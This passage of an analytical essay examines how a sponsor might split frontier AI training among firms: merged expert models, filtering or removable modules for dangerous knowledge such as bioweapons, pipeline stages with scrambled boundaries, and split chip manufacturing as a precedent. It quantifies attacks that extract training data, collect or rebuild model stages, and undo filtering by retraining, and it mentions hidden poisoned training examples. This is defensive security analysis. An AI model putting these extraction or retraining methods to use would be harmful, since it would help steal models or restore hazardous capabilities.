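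The router uses a numerical label to recognize each expert's subject. To make the label, the expert's owner uses a standard program to turn each document in a sample into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and adjusts the average during training. To score an expert, the router multiplies each number in the label by the matching number in the token's own list and adds up the products. If a token's numbers are 2 and 1, a mathematics label of 3 and 0 scores 6, while a news label of 0 and 3 scores 3. The real lists have 4,096 numbers. The router also subtracts a small amount from each private expert's score, because in training that expert was scored against only the public expert and never against the other private ones. The four highest-scoring experts process the token.

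Ai2 combines the experts by putting them and their labels into one model. It can then optionally tune the router on public documents that resemble the private ones. The operator can later remove an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and label, because the other experts never trained on that data. When Ai2 deleted the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

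Ai2 first tested the method with four experts on 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with the last step on public data only | 40.0 |
| Best single expert (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Separate models with their predictions combined | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on pooled data, equal computing power | 46.3 |
| One model trained on pooled data, twice the computing power | 51.5 |

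Keeping the data apart did little harm to performance here. FlexOlmo beat the pooled model that used the same computing power, though that model was trained on only half as much data. On a wider set of tasks, FlexOlmo with all eight experts averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. This gain of about 24 percent is well below the paper's headline figure of 41 percent.

The owners must still hand over their experts' weights, so Shi and colleagues tested whether the training data could be extracted from them. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, gave each model the opening of every document and had it generate ten continuations. The merged model produced a near copy of 0.7 percent of the documents, and the mathematics expert alone 1.6 percent. The figure for a public model not trained on them was 0.1 percent. The merged model's rate, about one document in 140, may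 be acceptable for web pages but might well not be for intelligence reports. For sensitive data the team recommends differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any one document.

### What the owners have to share

Every data owner needs a full copy of the starting model. Ai2 could give its model away, but a frontier project's starting model may be most of what the sponsor wants to protect. The sponsor could hand out an older public model instead, but the owners have to train their experts alongside the model those experts will join, so the finished product would be built on the older model.

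The merged model is also a single set of weights, so it can be copied as easily as any other model. Leaving each expert on its owner's machines would avoid this, but the router chooses experts separately in each of the model's 32 layers, so a single token might travel between firms dozens of times. This is worse than dividing the weights by layer, where a token passes through each firm once. Whoever merges the experts also can't inspect their training data, which might include examples that look harmless but teach bad behaviour.

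Post-training is harder to divide. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, made the experts much worse. The researchers suspect this is because post-training has to change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. They instead let each expert alter the shared layers in the later stages, then averaged the different versions. The merged model, with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, scored 49.1 overall, against 50.5 for one model retrained on everything. The gap was much larger in coding (49.9 against 59.6).

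This version also gives up some of the separation, because training the router requires a sample of every owner's post-training data, though five percent was enough. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that experts trained on a single objective drift apart and merge badly, so it trains each expert on a mixture of objectives. In a divided project, this would give up more of the separation, because each performer would need some material from outside its own compartment.

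None of these experiments comes close to frontier scale. The largest FlexOlmo model has 37 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in the biggest commercial models. The best evidence that the method might scale is a test in which Ai2 added experts for mathematics and code to a stronger model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The combined model scored 52.8, against 49.8 for Ai2's ordinary model with the same amount of training, but it needed 2.5 times as much computing power to run. Its experts were still copies of a 7-billion-weight model, and one laboratory had trained them all. Rival firms with their own software and schedules would probably find the method harder to use.

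### Leaving knowledge out

A sponsor may want most performers and customers to have a model without knowledge of one dangerous field. The simplest way is to filter that field out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8 percent of the main training set.

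Dropping whole documents discards harmless sentences along with harmful ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computing power. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents.

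*Gradient routing* lets the model learn the subject but is meant to confine that knowledge to weights that the developer can delete. A training text normally changes weights throughout a model. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and limited the changes those tokens could make in the first eight layers to a small group of neurons. After training, they deleted those neurons. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a refined version of the method to biology. This version handles incorrectly labeled documents better than filtering does, because once one part of the model specializes in biology, unlabeled biology texts mostly change that part too.

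*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) added a separate removable module for each of four subjects. The table compares the six experiments. "Unlearning" means training a finished model to suppress a subject.

| Experiment | Removed | Cost to other abilities | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Knowledge related to biological weapons | None observed in unrelated subjects | Resisted 300 million tokens |
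| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | Medicine | Slight loss in biology | Took 13 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Medicine | Some loss in biology, little elsewhere | Undone by 2.09 million tokens, or 0.10 million with filtering alone |
| Cloud and colleagues, 0.7 billion | Virology | Severe until brief repair training | Two documents left only a small deficit |
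| Shilov and colleagues, 0.25 billion | Biology | Like losing 5 to 6 percent of training compute | Undone by 92 million tokens, against 13 million for unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues, 0.8 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp code | Little | Resisted 0.5 million tokens about as well as filtering |

The retraining figures for filtering range from 100,000 tokens, about the length of a book, to more than 300 million, but they measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well the model predicted medical papers, and it might recover some of that ability just by learning their style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about the subject, which is closer to what a sponsor cares about. But their longest attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so it doesn't show how well the model would resist a state with thousands of chips.

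A filtered model can also use facts supplied in its prompt. The *Deep Ignorance* models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A lab that hosts the model itself could therefore keep a database on the subject for trusted users, but anyone who has the weights can supply their own documents.

The removable modules come closest to compartments inside a model. Roland and colleagues used Lisp, a little-used programming language, to stand in for a company's private code. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, so each user could get only the modules for the compartments they are cleared for. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five combinations they tested would have taken five times as much computing power.

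The method has a serious flaw for secret documents, though, because some of their contents could remain in the model after the operator removes the module. In the four-subject test, about half of the training batches from each subject also updated the shared weights, which makes the model better at the subject but separates that subject less cleanly. FlexOlmo avoids this problem by freezing the shared weights. With either method, the firm that assembles the model has all of its modules.

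Some subjects may also overlap too much to separate, since making vaccines takes some of the same knowledge as making biological weapons. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, the modules removed knowledge more thoroughly from larger models, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested them at frontier scale or checked whether the separation survives post-training. Filtering is closer to everyday use, and several leading developers say they already filter some harmful material out of their pretraining data. But when O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, none had given precise details of what their filtering removed or how well it worked.

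## Dividing the training run

FlexOlmo keeps the data separate but not the model. A sponsor that also wants to divide the model must keep its weights separate throughout training, because someone could copy a half-trained model and finish training it. Spreading a run over several firms' chips may keep the model from those firms, depending on what each firm's chips hold.

### Stages and copies

In *pipeline parallelism*, each party holds one *pipeline stage*, a shard made of consecutive layers. Suppose four firms train a model with 80 layers:

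- Forward: text → Firm A (layers 1–20) → Firm B (21–40) → Firm C (41–60) → Firm D (61–80) → predicted next token
- Back: Firm A ← Firm B ← Firm C ← Firm D ← error in the prediction

Firm A converts the text into numbers, runs them through its layers and sends the results, called *activations*, to Firm B. Firm B runs these through its own layers and sends the results to Firm C, which does the same for Firm D. Firm D predicts the next token, compares it with the real one and calculates *gradients*, which show how a small change in each weight or activation would change the error. It uses the gradients for its own weights to adjust them, and sends Firm C the gradients for the activations Firm C supplied. Firm C can then adjust its weights and send gradients to Firm B, and so on back to Firm A. The firms exchange activations and gradients but never share their weights.

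In *data parallelism*, every site holds the whole model and trains it on a different share of the text. The sites periodically combine their changes to keep their copies the same. This suits distant sites because newer methods reduce the communication between them, often by a factor of 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). However, all four firms would have the complete model, so data parallelism can split the cost of a run but can't withhold the result from any of them.

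In fully sharded training, which is common for very large models, each chip stores only a slice of each layer but fetches the other slices when it needs them for a calculation (Long, 2024, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*). So if four firms trained a model this way, each would receive all the weights during every training step and could keep them.

Pluralis Research, a company that wants people to train models together over the internet, has tried pipeline parallelism with outside contributors. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, by splitting it into seven stages. Over 40 days, contributors supplied 330 computers, mostly with consumer graphics chips. The activations passed between stages would normally overwhelm an ordinary internet connection, so the software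 compressed them about a hundredfold. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a conventional one in a data center.

The training run used two kinds of computer. Each "worker" held the weights of one stage and had information only about that stage. "Trainers" carried activations and gradients between stages and had information about the whole route, but held no weights. A sponsor could coordinate the project by running the trainers itself, without holding the model. But Pluralis's own computers also served as workers and regularly saved copies of the stages, so the company could have assembled the whole model.

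### Collecting the stages one at a time

A contributor to an open network might copy one stage, leave, come back under a new name and receive another. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a way to stop someone who keeps doing this until he has every stage. Suppose volunteers offer 400 computers and the attacker secretly owns four of them. His chances depend on four numbers:

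- *p* is the attacker's share of the computers, here 4 out of 400, or 0.01.
- *R* is the number of copies of each stage that the network keeps running in case some fail, here 4.
- *S* is the number of stages, here 8.
- *T* is the number of time steps. At each step, the network fills all 32 places at random.

The attacker has a chance of about pR, or 0.04, of getting a particular stage in one step. Over T steps this rises to roughly pRT, so his chance of getting all eight stages is roughly (pRT)^S. This estimate reaches 1 at T = 25, which is too high because it also counts the times he gets a stage he already has. The exact formula, [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S, gives 2.6 percent after 25 steps, 50 percent after 62 and 87 percent after 100. Training and serving a model can take millions of steps, so a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed.

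### Scrambling the boundaries

The defence is to keep changing the weights so that stages copied at different times don't fit together. For example, suppose Firm A's layer multiplies its input by 6 and Firm B's layer multiplies the result by 20, so together they multiply by 120. Firm A picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies its weight by it, while Firm B divides its weight by the same number. Both firms then delete the number. They repeat this with 5 and then with 0.5.

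| | Firm A's weight | Firm B's weight | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| After step 1 (random number 2) | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| After step 2 (random number 5) | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| After step 3 (random number 0.5) | 30 | 4 | 120 |

An attacker who copied Firm A's weight after step 1 and Firm B's after step 3 has 12 and 4, which multiply to only 48. To repair the model, he has to multiply by 2.5, the product of the last two random numbers. He may know the 0.5, because he had access to Firm B when Firm A sent it, but he had no access when the 5 was sent.

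In a real model, a random invertible matrix M takes the place of the random number. M is a square table of numbers, and its inverse is another matrix that exactly undoes its effect. The software inserts M and its inverse at the boundary between two stages, where they cancel out. It then multiplies M into the weights on one side and the inverse into the weights on the other, and discards both matrices. In one model that Long and colleagues tested, M had 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4 million numbers, so nobody could guess it. They mostly used matrices that rotate the activations without stretching them, because this keeps rounding errors small.

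An attacker can still bridge a gap of one step, since he knows the latest matrix. He therefore needs to get all eight stages within a window of three consecutive steps, so that he can convert the earliest and latest ones to match the middle. His chance of getting a particular stage in a given window is about 3pR, or 0.12, and his chance of getting all eight is 0.12^8, or about 1 in 23 million. There are T − 2 such windows in T steps, so his overall chance is about (T − 2)(3pR)^S. At T = 10,000 this is about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,300.

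Long and colleagues changed the matrices every 30 seconds when they measured the overhead of running a scrambled model. At that rate, those 10,000 steps would take about three and a half days, and the same formula gives the attacker about a 4.5 percent chance of success after a year. Using sixteen stages instead of eight would make that chance negligible.

The formula assumes that the attacker has a small share of a large pool, that the network assigns places at random and that most participants are honest. It also assumes that the attacker gets a new random assignment at every step. This favors the attacker, because the proposed system makes anyone who rejoins wait two steps. The protection relies on skip connections, which carry a transformer layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. They tie each stage's weights to the boundaries on both sides. In a model without them, the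 attacker would only need neighboring pairs of stages from nearby steps, and the estimated chance would reach 1 after about 71 steps.

The scrambling adds little overhead. It made a Llama model with 1 billion weights run about 3 percent slower and use about 10 percent more memory and 0.1 percent more bandwidth. After 10,000 changes, this model and a smaller one predicted text almost as well as before. In training tests on three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, scrambling added 1.6 percent to the training time and hardly changed the results. But these were all simulations on single machines, and they used a training algorithm called Muon. The more common AdamW stores squared gradients, which lose the plus and minus signs that the method needs. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, so its run couldn't have used the defence as published.

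Someone who has collected all the mismatched stages could try to train them until they fit. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama by scrambling the boundary between every pair of layers. The stitched model initially performed about as badly as an untrained one. Training it to a set accuracy took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to reach that accuracy from scratch, and at least 80 percent for a stricter target.

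The attacker might also work out the missing matrix by watching the same input pass through the model twice. In the example with ordinary numbers, an input of 1 leaves Firm A as 12 after step 1 and reaches Firm B as 30 after step 3. Dividing 30 by 12 gives the missing number, 2.5. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the network sends varied inputs along random routes and can check for fake activations. That seems right for training, when the weights are changing anyway. It's less convincing for a finished model, because an attacker who is also a customer can keep sending the same prompt until it passes through his computers at both times.

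### A project with four firms

A government project would probably have a handful of large firms, whereas Pluralis had hundreds of contributors. Suppose four firms each supply a quarter of the computers, so p = 0.25, while R and S stay the same. The approximate formula no longer works, because 3pR would be 3, and a probability can't exceed 1. The exact formula gives each firm a 77 percent chance of getting all eight stages in any given three-step window, and about a 5 percent chance of getting all eight in a single step, when the pieces fit together without repair.

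The sponsor would do better to give each firm fixed stages. Known contractors can't keep coming back under new names to collect the stages, as Long and colleagues feared. Scrambling would still help against an outside thief who broke into Firm A in March and Firm B in June, but not if the four firms agreed to copy their stages at the same moment. That would take only four executives, so it would be easier to organize than a conspiracy among hundreds of strangers.

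The 60 percent figure for repair may not apply here either, because four firms create only three boundaries, while the experiment scrambled the boundary between every pair of adjacent layers. Long and colleagues report repair results only for many mismatched boundaries. They mention that with a few, the best training settings were closer to those for fine-tuning a finished model than to those for training one from scratch, which suggests that repair might take less training.

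Even needing 60 percent of the computing power used to train a model might not deter a frontier lab from extracting it. Long's 2024 paper defined an unextractable model as one that takes more computing power to extract than to train from scratch, and the later experiment falls short of that. Long and colleagues argue that even 10 percent would very likely be out of reach for an individual attacker or a small group. But a performer with its own data centers and a budget for training frontier models could probably supply much more.

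A sponsor also has to decide how many firms hold each stage. If only one firm holds a stage, it has a veto over the model, but any breakdown there also stops the model. Breakdowns are common; Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

Spare copies at other firms would keep the work going, but they would weaken the veto and make collusion easier. Suppose Firm A holds stages 1 and 2, Firm B holds 2 and 3, Firm C holds 3 and 4, and Firm D holds 4 and 1. No single firm can then stop the model, and Firms A and C can assemble it together. Long calls the loss of the veto the "No-Off Problem", though he is writing about large open networks and thinks their transparency would reduce the overall danger.

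### Rebuilding missing layers

If three of four firms collude, they lack only the fourth firm's layers. Unlike a share in secret sharing, a pipeline stage contains real weights, so the three firms would have most of a working model and might be able to rebuild the rest.

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) tested this on small image classifiers. One party held the first few layers and another held the rest. The second party knew the missing layers' architecture but not their weights or input images, and it saw only the activations they produced. It guessed an image and a set of weights, then adjusted each in turn until its own version of the layers produced the activations it had received. This took one to five minutes per image on an ordinary computer.

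The table gives the percentage of new images that the rebuilt model classified correctly, with ten categories in each set.

| Layers missing | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98 | 88 | 71 |
| 1 | 97 | 86 | 58 |
| 3 | 94 | 81 | 55 |
| 6 | 63 | 16 | 19 |

The rebuilt model was nearly as good as the original on two of the three datasets when one layer was missing, but did little better than chance on the clothing dataset when six were missing. Withholding only the last layer also gave poor protection, because the attacker could work out the correct label of every training image from the gradients and use the labels to train a replacement.

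A frontier language model has many more layers and vastly more weights, so these percentages don't predict how well the same attack would work on one. In some ways, though, the three colluding firms would have an easier job. Erdoğan and colleagues had to guess the input images, but firms that can send prompts to the model know the exact input text. If Firm A holds the missing layers, Firm B also sees their output, and the colluders can train a replacement on as many input-output pairs as they can collect.

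They could also keep their own layers fixed and train only the missing ones on ordinary text. Long and colleagues warn that someone with a large part of the weights might get an equally good model this way with a fraction of the original computing power, but they don't measure how much. A sponsor should therefore avoid giving one performer nearly all the layers, or relying on a firm that holds only a few to act as a check. Equal shares are safer, but a performer might still be able to rebuild the missing layers.

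### How large such runs have been

The largest training run spread over separate participants, according to its developers in March 2026, produced a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed over the internet, about 17 at a time, and that each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed changes to the model. A validator tested samples of these changes to see whether they improved the model, so participants didn't have to trust one another.

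Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-70B. But the run used data parallelism, so every participant held the whole model. This didn't matter to the developers, because they published the weights.

Single operators train much larger models. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes an open project's run of 18 trillion tokens, planned to last about three months. The model has 535 billion weights but uses 23 billion for each token, and it isn't a frontier model either. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest earlier internet runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025. Covenant-72B is in the same range. For the other models, the table uses the common rule of thumb of six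 calculations per active weight for each training token.

| Run | Who held the weights during training | Computing power compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Each contributor held one stage of seven, and Pluralis could assemble them all | About one 18th |
| Covenant-72B | Every participant held the whole model | 1 |
| Marin | One operator | About 5 times, if completed as planned |
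| Grok 4 | One company | Roughly 1,000 times |

The gap between training runs conducted over the internet and those for frontier models has been narrowing. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that organizers can gather enough chips this decade.

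A government sponsor could pay for the chips and for fast lines between a few large data centers, so it wouldn't face the same limits. Larger models also suit pipelines better. Doubling the width of a model's layers roughly doubles the activations that cross each boundary but quadruples the calculations, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Still, Pluralis-8B used well under one ten-thousandth of the computing power that Grok 4 did, so it is weak evidence about a frontier run.

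Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, would be harder to run in stages, because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem for software to score. When the company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model over the internet, generating the attempts took four times as much computing power as the training. Each site that generates them normally needs the complete, up-to-date weights. If each firm held only its own stage, every token of every attempt would have to pass through every firm. Petals, a system that splits models across volunteers' computers in this way, reached 6 tokens per second with a model of 70 billion weights, according to Long and colleagues. At that speed, an attempt of 10,000 tokens would take about 28 minutes. A project could generate many attempts at once and use much faster connections, but each attempt of that length would still have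 to cross every boundary between firms 10,000 times.

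## What chip makers learned from splitting designs

Chip designers faced a similar problem long before anyone tried to divide a language model. Most own no factory, so they send their designs to a *foundry*, a company that makes chips for others. A dishonest foundry could copy the design, make extra chips to sell, or add a hidden malicious circuit called a hardware Trojan. In *split manufacturing*, the designer gives the untrusted foundry only part of the design and has a second foundry finish the chip.

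### One chip, two foundries

Foundries build a chip from the bottom up. They start with transistors, tiny switches that form logic gates, which combine ones and zeros. Above these they add several layers of metal wiring, numbered upward as metal 1, metal 2 and so on. The transistors and lowest wires are so fine that only the most advanced plants can make them. The upper wires are thicker, so older plants can make them too.

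In split manufacturing, an untrusted advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, then ships the unfinished chips to a trusted foundry, which adds the upper layers. The first foundry has every gate but not all the connections between them, so in theory it can't work out what the circuit does or where a hardware Trojan would do the most damage.

*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces split manufacturing to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford sent to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, around 2006. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, took up the idea in 2011 with its Trusted Integrated Chips program, which aimed to let American universities and companies use the best commercial foundries without exposing their designs or risking tampering. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading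 Edge* (2013), the government had made chips for its own programs at Fort Meade until 2006, and the trusted foundries it used afterwards couldn't supply everything it needed.

The five-year program started with 130-nanometer technology, then about a decade old. CIO's *US intelligence group wants to change the way chips are made* lists "100% assurance" that designs were safe among its goals. According to a notice on SAM Daily (2011), the government offered the research teams production runs for both halves of a chip, so they didn't have to persuade two foundries to work together. In one test, GlobalFoundries in Singapore made the lower part of some chips and IBM in Burlington, Vermont, finished them. Perez and Pagliarini report that the early demonstrations produced almost no faults and reduced performance by about 5 percent.

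### Guessing the hidden wires

Chip design software places connected gates close together, because short wires save space, power and time. In 2013 Jeyavijayan Rajendran and two colleagues showed that a foundry can use the gates' positions to guess the hidden connections, a method called a *proximity attack*.

Suppose the outputs of gates A, B and C disappear into the hidden wiring, while gates P, Q and R each lack an input. Each output goes to one input, so there are six possible arrangements. The foundry measures the distances, counting only horizontal and vertical steps because that is how the wires run:

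| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 7 | 4 |

A is closest to P, so the foundry connects them. B is closest to R, but the visible wiring shows that R's output already feeds B. Connecting B to R would create a loop, which designers rarely use in this kind of logic, so the foundry connects B to Q instead. Only R is left for C, so the foundry connects those two and has recovered all three wires.

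The designer could mislead the foundry by swapping the positions of P and Q. The foundry would then connect A to Q and B to P, and get only C right. But the swap would double the total length of the hidden wires from 10 to 20, making the chip slower and less efficient.

*Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues, 2017) measures how much a layout reveals with the formula H(X) − H(X|D), where X is whether two gates share a wire, D is the distance between them, and H is the uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability *p*, H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

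Three of the nine pairs in the example share a wire, so the uncertainty about whether a given pair does is 0.92 bits. Three of the four near pairs (those at a distance of 4 or less) share a wire and none of the five far pairs do, so knowing whether a pair is near or far cuts the average uncertainty to 0.36 bits. The layout therefore leaks 0.56 bits, or 61 percent of what the foundry wants to know. After the swap, one near pair and two far pairs share a wire, and the leak falls to 0.02 bits, or about 2 percent.

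As Sengupta and colleagues shuffled more of the gates in a real test circuit, the share of wires an attacker guessed correctly fell along with this measure. Shuffling all the gates protected the circuit best, but increased overheads such as power and wire length by as much as 600 percent.

### How well the attacks work

Real layouts are far more crowded, so the nearest input is often the wrong one. These results come from Perez and Pagliarini's survey:

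| Gates in circuit | Top layer the foundry sees | Attack | Hidden connections guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not given | Distance (2013) | 100% |
| 3,513 | Not given | Distance (2013) | 94% |
| 3,513 | Not given | Distance, retested (2018) | 42% |
| 3,513 | Not given | Distance and other clues (2018) | 93% |
| 94,249 | Not given | Distance and other clues (2018) | 17% |
| 847,000 | Metal 2 | Distance (2016) | 5% |
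| 847,000 | Metal 4 | Machine learning (2018) | 3% |
| 847,000 | Metal 6 | Machine learning (2018) | 2% |

The other clues include the direction a cut wire points and the number of gates one output can drive. The attacks did much worse on larger circuits, though one of the 2016 methods still produced a list containing the right connection 82 percent of the time.

The same attack on the same 3,513-gate circuit scored 94 percent in one study and 42 percent in another. The first study divided the circuit into blocks with few wires between them, which made guessing easier, while the second used one undivided layout. Perez and Pagliarini conclude that the security of split manufacturing is still debated, partly because researchers have no common set of tests. Many of the circuits researchers test are also tiny by modern standards.

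The last three rows are poor evidence on where to cut, because the attacks differ and the scores are all low. Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, compared two cuts on the same circuits. They trained a neural network on other layouts and had it choose the most likely partner for each cut wire from 31 candidates. On average it was right 11 percent of the time when the foundry could see only metal 1, and 66 percent when it could see up to metal 3. The averages leave out the largest circuits, which an older attack used for comparison couldn't finish in time. On the 94,249-gate circuit, the network got 24 percent right even with metal 3 visible.

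A lower cut is safer because it hides more wires, but it requires the trusted foundry to make very fine wiring. The designer split the chip to avoid needing a trusted foundry that advanced.

A follow-up paper, *Deep Learning Analysis for Split-Manufactured Layouts With Routing Perturbation* (Li, Patnaik and colleagues, 2020), tested a defense with less overhead. The defense blocks random patches of the lower wiring, which forces the design software to reroute wires. It reduced the share of correct guesses by about 23 percentage points on average and made power and timing each about 3 percent worse.

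All these defenses assume the foundry has no finished chip to examine. Someone who can buy one can feed it inputs and discard any guess at the wiring that would give different outputs. Perez and Pagliarini describe two studies that did this and recovered a working equivalent of every circuit they tested, including the one with 94,249 gates.

### Hiding a key

*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues, 2019) describes another approach, which locks the circuit with a secret 128-bit key. In the simplest kind of lock, an extra gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. The untrusted foundry makes these gates, but the upper wiring sets the key by connecting each gate to a constant 0 or 1. The designer places the sources of those constants at random, so their positions reveal nothing about the key.

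The foundry would have to guess all 128 bits, and its chance of being right is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 340 trillion trillion trillion. The defense works even if the foundry guesses every other wire correctly, but not if it can test its guesses on a finished chip.

An extended version, also called *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2022), moves the key into the chip's package, the casing that connects it to a circuit board. One untrusted foundry can then make the entire chip. A trusted packaging plant can cost as little as $50 million, compared with more than $1 billion for a foundry that adds the upper wiring.

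### Why the method didn't catch on

A 5 percent loss of performance might be acceptable for a secret military chip. Finding two suitable foundries is harder, because the upper wiring has to line up with the lower wiring within both foundries' tolerances. Memory blocks typically use four or five metal layers, so splitting the chip below the top of a block cuts through it, and the designer has to redo it. Chip companies also license ready-made blocks from vendors who may not share the full layout.

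Perez and Pagliarini found no industry-supported way to split a chip and doubted that the method would catch on without more cooperation between foundries. *SAFE-SiP* (2025) still lists alignment problems and dependence on trusted foundries among the method's drawbacks.

The idea fits more naturally with *chiplets*, small chips that manufacturers mount side by side on a silicon base called an interposer. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) proposes having untrusted companies make the chiplets and a trusted domestic plant make the interposer with older technology. The chiplet makers don't see how their parts connect. The interposer can also carry circuits that block a chiplet from reading memory it isn't permitted to use. In a simulated 64-core system, one version of these checks slowed programs by about 4 percent on average.

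For its most sensitive chips, the US government relies mainly on manufacturers it trusts with the whole design, and it has put far more money into them than into ways of using untrusted ones. The Pentagon and the NSA set up a Trusted Access Program Office in 2004, according to the National Academies, and the Pentagon's Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits trusted suppliers. In 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips in the United States for defense and intelligence, and the next year it took a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

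### Companies that keep a part at home

Businesses have long divided their know-how for similar reasons, especially where courts do little to protect it. Carliss Baldwin and Joachim Henkel's *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection* (2015) models an owner whose workers might take a secret to a competitor. The owner can trust them, license the secret or pay them to stay loyal, and dividing the secret changes what each option is worth.

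Suppose a secret earns its owner $100 million, and a rival who also had it could earn $30 million. Ten engineers know all of it, and each could sell it for up to $30 million. Matching that offer for all ten would cost $300 million, more than the secret is worth. Now suppose the owner divides the work so that two engineers know one essential part and the other eight know the rest. The owner then has to match the offer only for the two, which costs $60 million, because the eight have nothing complete to sell.

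*Conducting R&D in Countries with Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Minyuan Zhao, 2006) found signs that companies do something like this. It studied the patents of American companies, some of which had laboratories in countries such as China and India. The companies themselves made more use of the technology from those laboratories, and it was closely linked to their work elsewhere. A local imitator could copy an invention but would get little from it without the company's other technology. Because patents are public, this is evidence about who could profit from the research, not about whether anyone kept it secret.

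In *Hierarchical Segmentation of R&D Process and Intellectual Property Protection* (2010), Xiaohong Quan and Henry Chesbrough studied multinational companies' laboratories in China. The companies divided their research into segments and kept the core segments, which gave the others most of their value, in countries with stronger intellectual property protection.

An AI sponsor could copy this arrangement by assigning narrow tasks to different performers and combining the results itself. But the imitators in Zhao's paper lacked the rest of the company's technology, while a rival AI lab may already have the other pieces it needs.

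### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI training, like chip design software, optimizes the whole system at once. Each layer of a model adapts to the layers around it, so a firm that holds some layers has clues about the others. Chip designers can remove such clues by moving gates around, at some loss of performance. The closest equivalent for a model is to train its parts separately, which also tends to reduce performance and may still leave clues.

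A thief also needs less precision with a model than with a chip. One wrong wire can make a chip useless, so a foundry that correctly guesses 66 percent of the hidden connections still has a lot of work to do. A replacement for a missing model layer only has to approximate the original, and further training can improve it, as the experiments on rebuilding missing layers showed.

Neither kind of split protects against someone who can get the whole design elsewhere. Perez and Pagliarini note that a dishonest employee at the design company could steal the full layout, and whoever puts an AI project's parts together could likewise steal the complete system. Rivals can also test their guesses against the answers an AI company sells, much as some foundry attacks used a finished chip.

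The place to split a model is also less obvious. On a chip, the untrusted foundry does the part that needs the most advanced equipment, and the trusted one can finish the chip in an older plant. A language model's layers are mostly alike and need the same kind of hardware. A sponsor keeping 20 of 80 layers would have to do roughly a quarter of the computing itself. It could keep only one or two layers, but those would be the easiest to replace.

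The locked chip avoids this problem because the part the designer holds back is tiny, essential and random, so no one can guess it from the rest of the chip. A split key for encrypted weights works similarly, except that the weights normally have to be decrypted before the model can run.

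## Who puts the parts together

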